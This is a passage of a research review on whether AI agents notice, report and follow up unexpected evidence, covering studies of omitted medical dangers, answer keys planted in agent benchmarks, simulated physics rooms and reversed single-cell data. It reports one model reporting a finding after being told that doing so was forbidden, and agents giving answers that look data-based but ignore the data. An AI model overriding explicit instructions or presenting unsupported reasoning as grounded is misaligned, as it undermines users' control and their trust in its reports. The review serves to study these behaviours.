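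Posit concludes that the models mostly fail to see these artefacts, rather than seeing them and not mentioning them. Its evidence is that models consistently mention slightly more obvious artefacts. An earlier version of one scatter plot had a slightly denser cluster of odd points, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently pointed it out.

### Leaving out what the task did not ask for

A model can also leave out something important that it had no trouble detecting. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave models 64 written descriptions of medical scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and something dangerous, such as a collapsed lung under pressure or a widened aorta. The text stated the danger, so the models did not need to interpret an image.

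Each model received every description with three different instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings. The focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Let R be 1 if the response reports the danger and 0 if it does not. For one model and one description,

inattentional gap = R(open) − R(task)

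where the task is the focused or the strict instruction. Shin averages the gap only over descriptions with R(open) = 1, those for which the model did report the danger when asked openly. The average is therefore the share of dangers that the model can report but leaves out when it has a narrower job. Comparing each model with itself on the same description separates these omissions from a lack of ability.

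With the open instruction, all four models reported the danger almost every time. Their rates fell to between 8% and 53% with the focused instruction, and to zero with the strict one. The models produced the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so confusion about the task does not explain the lower rates.

Shin then repeated the comparison with images, placing a yellow star or a faint disc in different positions on 12 chest pictures to make 48 test images. Shin asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected.

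| Model | Reported the danger when assessing the nodule | Reported the star when counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |
| Range across the four when asked openly | About 100% | 79–96% |

A later check found that two of the 12 pictures were duplicates and two were not X-rays. Leaving these out did not change the direction of any comparison. Other language models judged whether each response mentioned the danger or the object. Two judges nearly always agreed, but Shin recommends that human experts check their judgments, especially on realistic medical cases.

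The length of the answer seems to affect whether models report the danger. In another experiment, Shin asked between zero and three specific questions about the nodule. With no questions, the models always reported the danger. With one, the rate fell close to zero and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. More questions made the answers longer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 began to report the danger again, reaching 88% with three questions. The OpenAI models stayed at zero, so longer answers are not enough for every model.

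More capable models did not reliably report the danger under narrow instructions either. On 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never reported it under either narrow instruction, though it returned many empty responses and only nine usable pairs remained for the focused one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83–96% of cases, once calling it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". It reported the danger 96% of the time even when told that mentioning other findings was forbidden and would count as failure. Shin suggests that developers may give different weight during training to following instructions and to reporting dangers.

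To the objection that these models are only doing what they were told, Shin replies that the same is true of people. Viewers miss the gorilla because the experimenter has told them to count passes. In a study that Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. On this view, instructions narrow attention, so obedience explains the gap but does not make it less real. Shin adds that a mistaken instruction does more harm the more faithfully a model follows it.

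The reply is convincing about harm, but less convincing about the comparison with inattentional blindness in humans. When a user orders a model to mention nothing else, its silence shows only that it obeyed. People who miss the gorilla still don't report seeing it when asked afterwards, whereas a model might name the collapsed lung if asked a second question. The focused instruction is better evidence because it doesn't forbid the model from mentioning other findings. A human radiologist given the same request would be expected to mention a collapsed lung, and Opus 4.8 shows that a model can do so and still complete the task.

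Shin also tested whether a second model could recover the missing findings. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, none of which mentioned the danger, and asked it to flag any critical finding the reports had left out. It flagged the danger in all 24 cases. On 24 similar descriptions with no such danger, it raised three false alerts. None of them invented an emergency. One disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and the other two flagged missing statements. Still, if one in eight descriptions without a danger triggered a false alert, most alerts would be false in settings where real dangers are rare.

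Posit's attempt to use a second model failed, even though that model also described the evidence correctly. The main difference from Shin's setup may be that Posit passed the description to the main model, which could overrule it. Shin counted a danger as reported if either model flagged it, so the first model could not overrule the second. A scaffold that uses a critic should probably send the critic's findings straight to the person reading the report.

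In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda had an agent rate charts that were deliberately flawed, with cluttered decoration, manipulated axes or distorted proportions, without telling it to look for errors. The agent often rated their appearance and readability fairly highly. A misleading chart can be attractive and easy to read, so the agent may have noticed the flaws and still given honest ratings.

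### Telling a failure to see from a failure to report

An experimenter can find out which failure has occurred by giving the same model the same material in a new conversation and asking openly whether anything is unusual. If the model now describes the irregularity, it was able to see it, but the original task kept it from reporting it. If the model still doesn't mention the irregularity, it probably could not see it. The experimenter also has to include material with no irregularities, because otherwise a model that finds something odd everywhere would pass the test. When Shin asked openly about chest images with nothing added to them, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of them.

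By this test, the omissions in Shin's study are failures to report. Most of the early failures on bluffbench probably are too, since a fresh copy of the model could describe the same plots correctly. The failures on bluffbench2 are harder to classify. Posit's observation that models do mention artefacts that are more obvious fits a failure to see, but it also fits a model that notices a faint oddity and decides it is too minor to mention. In Shin's driving scenarios, models asked to report on the car ahead omitted a hazard less often when it was more conspicuous. So how obvious something is can affect whether a model reports it, as well as whether the model sees it.

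When asked directly, the best agents still did not mention the artefact in at least two thirds of cases, which is stronger evidence that they could not see it. But the user asked in the same conversation, after the agent had already presented the plot as normal, so the agent may have stuck to its first account. Showing the agent only the image in a new conversation would remove this doubt.

The robotics videos in *Agon*, in which grippers close on empty air, leave the same doubt. *Agon* classes this as a failure of perception that no agent in the system could detect, even though one of them audits results. That suggests the models couldn't see the problem, but the auditor also has a narrow task and might leave things out for the same reason as the agent it checks. Asking the models an open-ended question about what happens in the videos would help determine whether they can't see the problem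 or just don't report it.

An open-ended critic can recover what another model left out, but it will not help much if it cannot see the irregularity either. In that case the agent may do better to run code on the data instead of relying on the picture. In bluffbench2, counting repeated values could reveal many stuck sensors, and measuring each point's distance from the fitted line could expose values imputed from that line. The agent has to think of these checks, or its scaffold has to run them every time.

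Instructions can also help. Models did better on the invented data in bluffbench when they ran in Posit's own agent, whose prompts stress correctness and sound statistics, than when they had minimal instructions. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which did about equally well both ways. Couch and Altman don't know which part of the prompts made the difference.

An agent could also notice a problem in its data and carry on as if the data were sound. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, introduces a test that measures separately whether an agent discovers a hazard in the data and whether it takes that hazard into account in its later work.

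## Whether agents follow up what they did not expect

An agent that comes across something it was not looking for has to decide whether to interrupt its plan. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, call recognising and investigating such observations, when they are relevant, "environmental curiosity". But Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents explore at random, and would reserve "curiosity" for systems that learn to predict their environment and choose actions that should improve those predictions.

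### Solutions left in plain sight

Engländer and colleagues took three existing tests of agents and put the solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench, agents do varied jobs on a Linux command line. In SWE-Bench Verified, they fix real software issues from GitHub, and in AppWorld, they do everyday errands, such as managing email and calendars, in simulated apps. For the first two, the solution was a script called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

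The agents made ten attempts at each task. An attempt counts as a discovery if one of the agent's commands brings the solution, or a mention of it, into the text the model receives. It counts as an interaction if the agent reads, runs or calls the solution, which the experimenters detected by searching its commands for the solution's name. If c of the n attempts at a task count, the chance that at least one of k attempts counts is

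1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging this over all tasks gives discovery@k or interaction@k. An agent that opens the solution in 2 of its 10 attempts at a task has an interaction@1 of 20% on that task and an interaction@5 of 78%. The table uses k = 1, for which both measures are simply the share of attempts.

| Test | Discovery | Interaction | Success rate of gpt-oss-120b without and with the solution |
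|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the experimenters fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, and the model called the command in 0.5%. In one attempt, the task was to message friends and roommates who had no Venmo account. In its reasoning, the model listed the available apps, including "solution", and went straight on to the phone app.

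The agents could use the solutions. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to find the script and run it, it did so in 95% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. Interaction with the script also rose, from 37% to 53%, when the experimenters merely asked the agent, as the script first appeared, whether anything it had observed could be relevant.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that, even under the best settings, agents ignore the solutions they discover in most attempts. On Terminal-Bench, this is true of gpt-oss-120b, which opened the solution script in 46% of the attempts in which the script appeared, but not of the other two models, which opened it in about 63%. The conclusion is much better supported for SWE-Bench Verified and AppWorld.

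All three models date from 2025, which is old for this field. Newer models did far better than 2025 models on the first bluffbench, and newer agents may also be better at following up what they find.

### Whether ignoring an answer key is good conduct

An agent that finds an answer key and leaves it alone might be doing the right thing, as a student would be in an exam. To check this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 judge the attempts in which an agent discovered the solution but did not interact with it. They gave it what the agent wrote in the three turns after each appearance of the solution. They then checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them.

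The judge found no attempt in which the agent suspected a trap. In at most 5% of attempts, the agent said it would rather solve the task its own way. On SWE-Bench Verified, the agents' reasoning did not mention the solution in at least 97% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in half of them, and in another 45% it mentioned the script and moved on.

A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because training might have taught it to pass over answer keys without mentioning them. Two other facts make this less likely. The Terminal-Bench instructions required the agent to investigate every file it discovered, so an agent that left the script unopened was disobeying. The experimenters also renamed the file README.md. Agents routinely open files with that name, and an agent avoiding answer keys would have no reason to skip one, but gpt-oss-120b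 opened it about as often as before (37.5% of attempts, compared with 37.1%).

So the objection mostly doesn't hold for these models, but it could for others. An agent that told its user there was an answer key in the folder, and that it had not used it, would get an interaction score of zero, even though this is arguably the best response to finding the key. Repeats of the experiment on newer models should also count how often agents report what they found.

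The judge's findings also don't clearly separate failing to notice something from failing to follow it up. A discovery means only that the words reached the model, and an agent that never mentions them again may not have recognized that they mattered. Agents planned to look at the solution and then failed to do so in at most 3% of cases.

### What makes follow-up more or less likely

More reasoning before each action substantially raised the interaction rate on two of the tests. As gpt-oss-120b went from low to medium to high reasoning effort, its rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 28% to 37%. On SWE-Bench Verified it rose from under 1% to 17%, and on AppWorld it stayed near zero.

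Explicit instructions helped too. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b opened the script in 23% of attempts on Terminal-Bench. Telling it to first explore its environment raised this to 29%, and adding "Be curious" made almost no further difference. Telling it to investigate every file raised the rate to 37%. This was the most effective prompt, and the headline figures for Terminal-Bench were already obtained with it. It also gave the best results on the original test, where there was no solution to find, raising the success rate from 40% to 44.5%.

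Giving agents an extra tool, by contrast, reduced follow-up. On SWE-Bench Verified, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor. Adding the editor lowered interaction with the solution from 17% to 11% in one scaffold and from 16% to 8% in another. The agents that opened the solution did so at about the same point with or without the editor, so the editor seems to prevent follow-up rather than delay it. The researchers suggest that an agent with only a command line has to examine its environment to make progress, while an agent with an editor starts editing.

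The paper also says that the settings that most increase curiosity give the best performance on the unmodified tests. This is true of the prompts but not of the editor, which raised success rates but made agents less likely to follow up what they found. A developer who chose tools only by how many tasks the agent completed would keep the editor and miss the drop in follow-up.

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks also reduced follow-up. The experimenters trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on the broader mix of command-line tasks. When the solution was available, the broadly trained model called it at least once in ten attempts on 42% of tasks, compared with 27% for the narrowly trained model. On the unmodified AppWorld, the narrowly trained model solved more tasks with a single attempt (44% compared with 35%). With ten attempts, the broadly trained model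 solved slightly more (64% compared with 62%), which suggests that it tried a wider range of approaches.

Training on the same kind of task is not always harmful, though. On SWE-Bench Verified, the model trained on software repairs opened the solution in 21% of attempts, compared with 15% for the model trained on command-line tasks, although this comparison rests on a single training run.

How the experimenters selected training examples may have contributed to the problem. For each task they generated five runs with gpt-oss-120b and kept the shortest successful one. Runs in which the agent looks into something unexpected will usually be longer, so this rule would tend to remove the behaviour they were studying.

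Engländer and colleagues then tried three ways to train environmental curiosity. They selected examples in which the agent's first turns showed curiosity, removed files partway through a run and added them back so that the agent had to deal with a changing environment, and inserted adversarial turns from which the agent had to recover. None of these increased interaction. They suspect that the difficulty comes from learning by example, because the environment rarely contradicts the plan in an expert's successful run, so the model learns to look for particular information and act on it but gets no practice at noticing anything else. All three attempts relied on imitation, so they are little evidence about methods that reward exploration directly.

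### Rooms with one altered law

A solution file is useful, but it doesn't show that any of the agent's beliefs are wrong, whereas an anomaly may. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested agents on anomalies. Their framework, LongChang, places an agent in one of 15 simulated rooms with balls and boxes. One room obeys ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, every third collision between the red ball and the blue ball sends both upwards.

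The instructions begin "Explore freely and report what you learn" and do not mention altered physics. The agent can push, throw, hold and release objects, or wait and watch. It can also design apparatus, such as a pendulum to test whether gravity is tilted. It has up to 100 turns and writes a note before each action. The final report may include only interpretations that already appear in the notes, so the agent can't make up an explanation afterwards.

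Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judges each report against the true law and the full record of the exploration. A report counts as a discovery only if it is both correct and supported. A correct report must identify the law, the objects it affects and the conditions that trigger it. For a report to be supported, every claim in it must follow from experiments the agent ran.

| Model | Correct | Supported | Discovery |
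|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten other models | 0–7.1% | 0–38.1% | 0% |

The fifteenth room shows what following up an anomaly involves. A constant force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. An agent that pushes the red ball therefore sees it come to rest like any other ball, then later start moving again with nothing touching it.

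GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball stop and inferred that no lasting force was acting on it. Later, while the model was holding the blue ball for a planned collision test, the red ball started moving again. The model corrected its inference, postponed the test, and measured how long the red ball took to restart. It then checked whether pushing the blue ball would also reset the delay, found that it did, and worked out the law.

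Gemini 3.7 Flash began from the same state with the same prompt and saw a similar restart, but it continued its planned tests and never investigated the motion. This fits its general behaviour, since it ended every exploration early, after 11 turns on average. GPT-6 Astra was also unreliable in this room, with a discovery rate of 33%.

In another room, balls swap colours when they touch. GPT-6 Astra saw a red ball and a blue ball change colour in one collision and change back in the next. This could mean the balls exchange colours, or that each ball flips between red and blue. It then collided two red balls, which would both have turned blue if each ball flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

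More often, GPT-6 Astra found something real but did not work out the full law. In a room where red balls attract each other, it showed in one report that the two red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. The judge counts this as supported but incorrect. The low discovery rate therefore understates how often the model noticed something strange. Unlike solution injection, LongChang has no separate score for noticing, so a zero could mean that a model missed the anomaly, ignored it, or investigated it without reaching the full law.

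### How far to trust the LongChang results

Judging by the percentages, each room was run three times, so GPT-6 Astra's 16.7% is seven discoveries in 42 runs. If the runs were independent, its true rate could be from about 8% to 31%, and a model with no discoveries in the same number of runs could still have a true rate of up to about 8%. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between seven discoveries and none.

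The judge is a bigger worry. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in seven runs and GPT-6 Astra in eight, so almost all the difference between them comes from the check on evidence. Seven of the twelve models never passed that check, even though a report of ordinary, well-supported observations would have been enough. This suggests that the way these models write reports might be at fault, perhaps because they tend to add a claim their evidence doesn't support. OpenAI also makes both the judge and the two models with the highest scores for evidence. Yang and colleagues used no human annotation. If human experts graded even a few dozen of the reports, they could show whether Claude Opus 5 argued badly from its experiments or the judge was too harsh.

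Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | Discovery rate | Discoveries in 42 runs | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 16.7% | 7 | 39 |
| Given a task and a clue | 28.6% | 12 | 31 |
| Limit of 500 turns | 14.3% | 6 | 41 |
| No tool-building | 4.8% | 2 | 39 |

In the second condition, the agent received instructions to identify and verify any rules beyond ordinary physics that the room might contain, along with a clue specific to the room. Discoveries rose from seven to twelve, and the agent used fewer turns. Because it received the task and the clue together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Even with both, the agent failed in more than two thirds of runs, so most of its difficulty lies in working out the law once it knows there is something to find.

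Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference because the agent still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved. Discoveries fell from seven to two when the agent could not build apparatus. It is plausible that building apparatus helps, since a weighing platform or a pendulum can reveal things that pushing balls around cannot. But the effects of the clue and of tool-building are each based on only five runs, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

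The room with ordinary physics tests for false alarms. Across all twelve models, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this room (36.1%) because they claimed that a physical law had been altered or explained ordinary physics without enough evidence. In one rejected report, DeepSeek-Flash noticed that a ball travelled further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. The tile was only decoration, and the ball had already been moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

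GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had no reports rejected in this room, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had all three of theirs rejected. Claiming anomalies freely did not help those two models in the altered rooms, where GLM-5.3 identified the law in 5% of runs and Kimi K3 in 2%.

In a further experiment, a model designed three harder rooms based on the mistake that GPT-6 Astra had made and corrected in the fifteenth room. One combined the pausing northward force with a second law, under which the green ball copies the red ball's launch velocity after 12 seconds. GPT-6 Astra recorded the red ball drifting and the green ball moving intermittently, but found neither timing rule. It made no discoveries in the three rooms, although the judge found all its reports well supported.

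### When someone else supplies the puzzle

In most tests of scientific discovery, the agent is told that there is something to explain. For example, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles with unfamiliar laws. Some worlds have forces that change over time or sources that the agent cannot see. The agent is told to discover the laws and that they may differ from our own. In each round, it sets the starting positions and speeds of test particles and sees how they move. At the end, it submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. It passes only if another model rates the explanation at least 9 out of 10 and the program's error is small.

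The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately but passed only 22% and 36%. These figures can't be compared directly with LongChang's, because the worlds, models and scoring all differ. But the failures show whether agents follow up surprises they have been told to expect.

Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 50 failed runs, 30 of its own and 20 by GPT-5.5. In ten of them, eight by Claude and two by GPT-5.5, the main problem was that the agent produced or received a contradiction and did not act on it. A separate classification of the same runs found four in which Claude had dismissed a real effect as noise. The counts are rough because Claude was judging its own work and each run received only one main cause.

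In a world with ten invisible sources of force, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain. It attributed this to noise and to the chaotic paths of particles that pass close together. Neither model proposed hidden sources in any run. In another world, with three kinds of particles, Claude twice derived the differences between the kinds from the data, then discarded them as overfitting, that is, fitting noise in the sample. In the same world, GPT-5.5 fitted its law to the data four times in a row and got the same poor match each time, but did not try a different kind of law.

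These agents knew that the physics might be strange and had no other task to distract them. They behaved more like the scientists Chinn and Brewer describe, who see the data but find a reason not to change their theory. Noise and overfitting are reasonable explanations because both are common in real research, but Claude could have tested them by repeating the measurement or placing a particle near the suspected source.

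*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents even more help by supplying the anomaly itself. Each of its 26 tasks starts with a puzzling observation from a field such as neuroscience, astrophysics or plasma physics. In one, different models of heat and particle transport predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. The agent has four hours and a simulator to find out why. The mechanism it proposes gets a prediction score based on how well it predicts new data, and an insight score equal to the share of experts' questions it can answer, such as why ice deforms differently when compressed and when stretched.

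| | Prediction | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The best agents nearly matched people at prediction but fell well short on insight. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their scores come from research with no four-hour limit and the experts based some of the questions on that research's findings. On the other hand, the two models that judged the insights could run further experiments to work out what a mechanism implied. When the judges counted only insights that the agent had stated and tested itself, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%.

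Experts who read the agents' records listed "interesting observations without further exploration" among the common failures. In the fusion task, GPT-6 Astra recorded how the transport models responded to changes in temperature and density, but did not explore whether a different kind of turbulence could improve the reactor's performance. Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that one of its results might be an artefact of a lower limit in the simulation, but did not reduce that limit and look again, although it could have.

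The same agents sometimes followed up very well. While studying a simulator of the brain's response to speech, GPT-6 Astra designed a test using two recordings that were identical for 25 seconds and then differed. The simulated responses already differed in the first ten seconds. The agent concluded that the simulator was flawed because later sound was affecting its earlier responses, and noted that this was not evidence that a real brain anticipates sounds.

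Telling the agent what to aim for helped here, as it seemed to in LongChang. On two of the problems, Geng and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should also be useful for future exploration. Insight's contribution to its overall score rose by 10 percentage points on one problem and 8 on the other. Giving it the experts' questions in advance raised the contribution by 33 and 16 points. But a scientist facing a new phenomenon has to come up with the questions as part of the work.

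### What agents do with no task at all

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents "You have no external task and can do what you want" and ran each for ten cycles, carrying the output of each cycle into the next. The agents could store notes and message a human operator, but could not run code or search the web. He ran each of six models from 2025 three times.

The runs fell into three patterns. In seven, including every run by GPT-5 and o3, the agents set themselves a project and worked through it. In one of these, o3 started from the behaviour of ant colonies, invented a variant of a search algorithm based on that behaviour, and wrote a program to test it, but had no means of running the program. In four runs the agents experimented on themselves, and in the other seven, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, they philosophised about their own nature.

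The model therefore heavily influenced what an agent investigated, although each model had only three runs. The agents also had little to look at except their own notes. The prompt described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore, so even this experiment did not quite test what they do unprompted.

One run did contain a small anomaly. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead. It noticed the failure, called it a "fascinating result" and planned another experiment in which it would predict only whether its first action would be internal or external, which is much easier to get right. It also explained the failure afterwards by saying that consulting its notes first was "consistent with my nature", but it could have said much the same about almost any other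 action.

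## Whether agents change their minds when evidence contradicts them

An agent can follow up an anomaly and still keep the belief it contradicts, though GPT-6 Astra did correct its belief about the red ball in LongChang. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents revise their beliefs like this, using more than 25,000 agent runs on problems from eight scientific domains. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure. In others it had to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a closed circuit were connected.

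### Turning a run into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn the written record, or trace, of each of 626 runs into a graph. The model labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer, then linked them with arrows to show, for example, that a test addresses a hypothesis, that evidence contradicts it, or that a new hypothesis replaces an old one. The researchers then searched the graphs for predefined patterns, such as a hypothesis with no arrow to a test, which is an untested claim, or evidence with no arrow leading onward, which the agent ignored.

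In 68% of the traces the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and in 53% it left a hypothesis untested. It revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%. One agent looked up 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, and then guessed without consulting the list. Another proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It noted the discrepancy and submitted the molecule anyway.

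A trace counts as ignoring evidence if a single piece goes unused, so an agent that gathers a lot of evidence has more chances to be counted. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Ignored evidence was most common (82%) in domains where the agent follows a procedure, but many outputs in those domains may only confirm that a step worked. The 60% rate in domains that require forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying.

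| Share of traces in which the agent… | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Never revised any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the three models, ignored evidence most often and also revised most often, probably because it gathered more evidence and proposed more hypotheses. A revision appeared in 41% of its traces and an unresolved contradiction in 23%. So when this model registers a contradiction, it may respond more often than the headline figure of 26% suggests.

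The annotation may also exaggerate how much evidence agents ignored, because evidence an agent used can look ignored if the annotating model left out an arrow. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with the model's annotations 95.7% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other. But they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows that were there, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the model missed any arrows. It could have missed some because it was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of and it read each trace in short, overlapping windows.

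All three models are old for this field. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025. After a refutation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its view about twice as often as GPT-4o did, so current models may well do better.

Ríos-García and colleagues blame the underlying models rather than the scaffolds. They asked each model questions about each domain and estimated its ability with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

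P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns any number into a probability. They then used these abilities, along with other factors, to predict success on the research tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

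These shares are about success, so they don't show what makes an agent revise its beliefs. The comparison also covered only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. A scaffold that changed how the agent handles evidence might matter far more.

### Whether the answer comes from the data

An agent's trace can look fine even when its answer does not depend on the data. To test for this, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each with data from a published study that support the correct answer, and made three altered versions of each data set. The first shuffled the cells and genes but left the evidence intact, the second removed the evidence, and the third reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They recomputed the relevant statistic on every file to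 confirm that each edit had worked, then ran the same agents on all the versions with the same prompt.

One question was which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells" in the human hamstring tendon, with the options PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The correct answer is PECAM1, the gene whose activity in the original file most distinguishes endothelial cells from the rest. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, which made PAX7 look like the endothelial marker, and Opus still answered PECAM1.

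Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of runs that meet all of these conditions:

- the answer on the original data is correct;
- with the evidence removed, the agent changes its answer or says that the data cannot decide;
- with the evidence reversed, the agent chooses the option that the data now support.

All 16 runs on the hamstring question were correct with the original file. Five of them followed the swap, and three reacted to the deletion. Those three did both, so evidence-grounded accuracy on this question is 3/16, or 19%.

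| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude models scored 95% with the data, 83% without any data and 41% on the grounded measure. Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest grounded score, partly because it sometimes changed its answer after a deletion without saying that evidence was missing. If the agent has to say that evidence is missing, every model scores between 17% and 28%.

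Some of the failures on removed evidence are hard to blame on the agents. The hamstring question is about what researchers used, and deleting a gene from a file doesn't change that. The agents also had to pick an option. In 35% of the runs with evidence removed, the Claude agents said that the data were insufficient to settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the credit these agents received for the original answer fell by more than half.

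The reversed evidence is a better test, because the data support one of the options. The Claude agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. To check whether the agents were just bad at analysing the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, both in the files and in the text. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could read the reversed data, and when they didn't follow it, the usual reason was probably that they recognised the genes.

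Zhang and Li also argue that nobody can tell from a single run whether an answer came from the data. In their proof sketch, they take any run on the original data, including its recorded actions and final answer, and imagine two agents that would both produce it. If the evidence were reversed, one agent would switch to the newly supported option and the other would keep its answer, so only the first agent's answer depends on the data. But a grader who has only the original run and the answer key sees the same material for both agents and must give them the same score.

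The argument is sound, but it shows only that we can't be certain the answer came from the data. If the record shows an agent computing each gene's activity and choosing the highest, the answer is still more likely to have come from the data. But the hamstring question shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. Opus's record on the original file read like the work of a careful analyst.

Language models acting as judges have the same difficulty. Zhang and Li gave a judge the agent's record and the original answer key, but did not tell it that the data might have been edited. In only about 12% of comparisons, a run that followed the reversed evidence outscored one that did not. This rose to 83% when the instructions warned the judge that matching the key was not enough.

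### When it is reasonable to keep a strong belief

An agent shouldn't abandon a well-established fact just because one file contradicts it. It is presumably much more likely that the file is mislabelled than that biologists are wrong about a gene as well known as PECAM1. An agent that kept the established view of PECAM1 would be right, as were the physicists who doubted OPERA's result.

An ideal Bayesian would also follow the data more readily if it lost its prior knowledge about the genes, so the rise from 58% to 93% doesn't show that the agents reason badly.

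But the same reasoning implies that the file is probably faulty, and the agent should say so. In some runs, the agent said that the swapped labels looked wrong. In most runs that kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict, so in Chinn and Brewer's terms it ignored the data instead of rejecting them. Still, the agents seemed to notice a problem, since they claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

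A strong prior also does little to justify ignoring reversed data that look ordinary. Some of the edits changed only the proportions of different cell types, which shouldn't seem impossible to a biologist. Agents followed these reversals 67% of the time, only slightly more than the 61% for reversals overall.

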